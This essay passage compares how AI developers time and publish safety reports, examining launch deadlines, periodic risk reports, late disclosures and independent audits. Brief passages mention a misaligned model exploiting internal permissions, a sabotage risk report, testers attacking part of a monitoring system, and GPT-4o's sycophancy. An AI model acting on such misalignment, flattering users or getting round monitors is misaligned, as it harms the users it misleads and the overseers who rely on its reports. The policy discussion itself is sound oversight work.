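Shah's main objection to launch deadlines is that requiring companies to finish their tests before launch encourages them to choose quick tests over good ones, because they keep launch schedules as short as they can. Anthropic had a similar problem with its own three-month limit for testing. In the October 2024 entry of its public log of changes to its framework, Anthropic (2026) admitted finishing a round of tests three days late. It said the delay had produced better tests, and it extended the limit to six months to avoid rushed work. Three extra months was a large extension for a three-day overrun, but the deadline had created a real problem.

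The final version of a model may also arrive too late for a full set of tests. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) disclosed that outside testers had examined "a similar earlier version". Google had also run its main biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear tests on an earlier version, with only limited extra testing of the final one. This resembles what happened with o1, except that Google explained it in the report itself.

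But a rule could set a deadline for publishing without setting one for testing. A company that relied on tests of an earlier model could state on launch day which model it had tested, when, and why it thought the results still applied. That might take two pages, and the company wouldn't have to rush any tests. Shah's argument is therefore much stronger against a rule requiring new tests before every launch than against one requiring a report.

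Shah also made an exception for a model's behaviour. Capabilities grow fairly smoothly from one model to the next, so a company can leave a safety margin and rely on recent tests. A model's inclination to do harm is less predictable, because small changes in post-training can have large effects. Shah said Google therefore tests for things like help with suicide notes or incitement to violence before every launch. Google has those results by launch day, so Shah's argument doesn't justify withholding them.

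A harder problem is that a test can be good enough for a company's own decision before it is stable enough to publish. Shah said that Google had relied partly on an unfinished hacking test to rule out a critical level for Gemini 3 Pro. Google gave few details because it expected to change the test, and would then have had to explain in the next report why the scores weren't comparable. Wiblin pointed out that a cynic would find this convenient. Shah replied that outsiders would need at least as much detail as an academic paper to check such work, and that Google couldn't write that in time for a launch.

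Shah sees a launch report mainly as a record of the company's formal decision that a model is safe to release. Wiblin objected that outsiders also use these reports to judge how open a company will be once its models are truly dangerous. Shah replied that this asks companies to spend effort just to signal concern, when that effort should go into work that improves safety. He has a point, especially when a safety team has to write the document. But a report that records only a decision doesn't resolve the original complaint, because the public still has to take the evidence on trust.

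Some faults show up only in use. No launch report could have warned of GPT-4o's sycophancy, for example, because OpenAI had no test for it. Such faults are a reason to publish a second report after a few months of use, but they don't excuse a company for not publishing one at launch.

The last objection is that publishing at launch may be too late. Shah thinks a misaligned model could do damage more easily inside its developer, where it may have many permissions, than outside, where it can't reach its own trained parameters. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) says the company used Claude Opus 4.6 internally before releasing it, as it had with its other frontier models. This is a serious weakness in any rule based on public release, but it is a reason to publish earlier and doesn't justify publishing after launch.

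### Google's reports by model family

In its card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google promised one detailed technical report per model family and said the next would come once the 2.5 series was generally available. Individual models would get shorter cards, which Google might update. Google also said it would test for dangerous capabilities at regular intervals and after any exceptional jump in ability, and rely on its alert thresholds between tests.

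This saves a lot of repeated work when a family has many variants, but the most detailed document comes last, when people may already have been using the first model for months.

The safety margin faced a difficult test within three months. In May 2025 Google wrote that models developed before its next regular tests were unlikely to reach a critical level, leaving aside one level for cybersecurity. On 1 August it released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) reports that the model reached the alert threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Google couldn't yet tell whether it had also reached the critical level. By November Google had concluded that the model had not reached that level.

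Testing only at regular intervals might have missed this, but Google had judged Deep Think exceptional and run its full set of tests. It had also added safeguards before release. OpenAI, by contrast, generally treated tests of the ordinary versions as covering its parallel-reasoning Pro models.

Google also published the card on the day of release and marked the weapons question as needing more evaluation. A company can therefore publish its report at launch and state which work is unfinished.

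Google has since become stricter about testing. Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), dated 17 April, Google assesses each new frontier model for critical capabilities before the first external release, with a possible exception for small groups of trusted testers. The disclosure terms are much weaker. Google "aims" to inform governments if a model reaches a critical level and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety, and may consider telling other organisations. The framework does not promise a public report by launch. Google DeepMind publishes summaries of its results in model cards and the full results in separate safety reports.

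### Anthropic's periodic reports

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires a Risk Report every three to six months. In the version dated 8 July, each report covers all of Anthropic's public models, and some internal ones, as of a date no more than 30 days before publication. The first report appeared in February 2026 and the second on 14 August, so the next is due by mid-February 2027. Anthropic still publishes a system card with each new model, so it is a poor example of periodic reports replacing launch reports.

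The August report contained things that no launch report would have covered. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), the report was 186 pages long and revealed an unreleased model more capable than Claude Mythos 5. TNW's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an 11-month gap in safeguards that Anthropic also disclosed. The gap came from how Anthropic ran its systems rather than from any one model, so readers wouldn't expect to find it in a system card. Mowshowitz had been sceptical of periodic reports, but wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that his scepticism had been wrong, because Anthropic was revealing a lot that it didn't have to.

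These reports can take a long time to cover a new model. The August report described the position on 15 July, and Mowshowitz remarked that a month's delay would have seemed fine a year earlier but now felt long. The policy allows much longer delays. A model released the day after a cut-off date would miss that report, which might come out up to 30 days later, and then wait another six months for the next one, or about seven months in all.

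Anthropic tries to close this gap by promising an extra analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed in public. It also promises one within 30 days of deciding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. Anthropic itself judges whether a model meets either condition. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz made a similar complaint about the whole policy, writing that the company promises to make a good argument and then decides what counts as one.

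Outside review helps with that, but takes time. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR judged that the report did not adequately support Anthropic's conclusion that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR was criticizing the argument, not finding that the risk was high. It expected Anthropic to revise the public report in response. METR's summary is dated 8 May, 92 days after the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the main model under discussion.

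The policy requires an outside review only if a report both covers a model that could automate AI research and leaves important information out of its public version. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee Anthropic, can also ask for one. TNW noted that the Trust had not done so for the August report.

### A model overtaken in 56 days

GPT-5.2 Pro shows why a delay can matter. OpenAI released it on 11 December 2025, and the two researchers who noticed that its safety report was missing estimate that Claude Opus 4.6 overtook it in biology 56 days later, on 5 February 2026. The table shows when a report would have appeared if OpenAI had taken as long as companies took with three earlier releases.

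| Same lag as | Days after launch | Report published | Time left before Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep research | 22 | 2 January 2026 | 34 days |
| Grok 4 | 42 | 22 January 2026 | 14 days |
| GPT-4o | 87 | 8 March 2026 | None (31 days too late) |

A report that came as late as GPT-4o's would have described a superseded model. OpenAI itself had released GPT-5.4 Pro three days earlier. Anyone who wanted to know how much the best public model could help with dangerous biology would have got an answer that was a month out of date.

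A report on a superseded model still has uses, because some customers keep using the old model and researchers who track how quickly a dangerous ability is growing need past results as well as current ones. The 56 days are also only an estimate based on a few biology tests, and other tasks might give a different figure. Still, the example weakens the case for taking three months to write a better report. It also weakens the case for periodic reports, since a model could take the lead and be overtaken between two of them.

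### Possible compromises

A developer could publish a short report at launch and give a date for the full one. Anthropic came close to this with Claude Opus 4.6. In the system card at launch, Anthropic said it had prepared a report on the risk of sabotage by the model and would publish it "shortly after the launch", which it did five days later. METR, which had an unredacted copy, found the evidence generally clear but wanted more analysis in places (*Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, 2026).

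Publishing a short report at launch and a second one later takes a company little extra work, though it may be embarrassed if the second is late. But the company could save the bad news for the second report, when fewer people are paying attention. The short report should therefore list the tests that are unfinished, as Google did for Deep Think. It should also give a specific date for the second report, because nobody can hold a company to a promise to publish "shortly".

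Companies can publish a system card at launch and correct it later. Six days after publishing the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic changed "a 1M token limit" to "an unlimited token budget" in the description of one test. (A token is a short piece of text.) The card's change log gives both wordings. OpenAI's log entry on HealthBench is less useful because it omits the old scores.

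A more important correction came three days after Anthropic published its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview. The company clarified that its testers had attacked one key component of a monitoring system, not the whole system. People who read only the first version may have been too reassured. Someone has to maintain a living card for as long as the model is in use, and readers have to come back to it. Even a complete change log covers only changes to the document, so it won't show a model update that the company has decided not to mention.

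After accidentally testing GPT-5.2 Pro, researchers recommended fast independent testing and thought the main obstacle was money. Their test cost $6,000, so ten like it would cost $60,000 for one model, though most models are cheaper to run than a Pro version. That is a modest sum for a foundation, and the testers wouldn't have to wait for a company to publish anything.

However, the team would usually have to test a model with its filters on. Google tested Deep Think's capabilities without the new safeguards, which outsiders can't do unless the company helps. The team would also miss internal models and failures like Anthropic's missing filters, and the public would already be using the model by the time the results came out.

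Auditors with access to a company's staff and unpublished results could see far more. Wiblin compared this to central banks' supervision of commercial banks, and Shah said it was almost exactly the model to aim for. Singer and colleagues also want government bodies to verify what companies disclose, and think California needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate AI systems.

Such auditors would be expensive and would need to protect very sensitive information. Shah doubts that many outside evaluators can match Google's security when the subject is weapons of mass destruction. The public would see only what the auditors were free to publish. The auditors would rarely finish by launch day, so customers would still need something to read from the company in the meantime.
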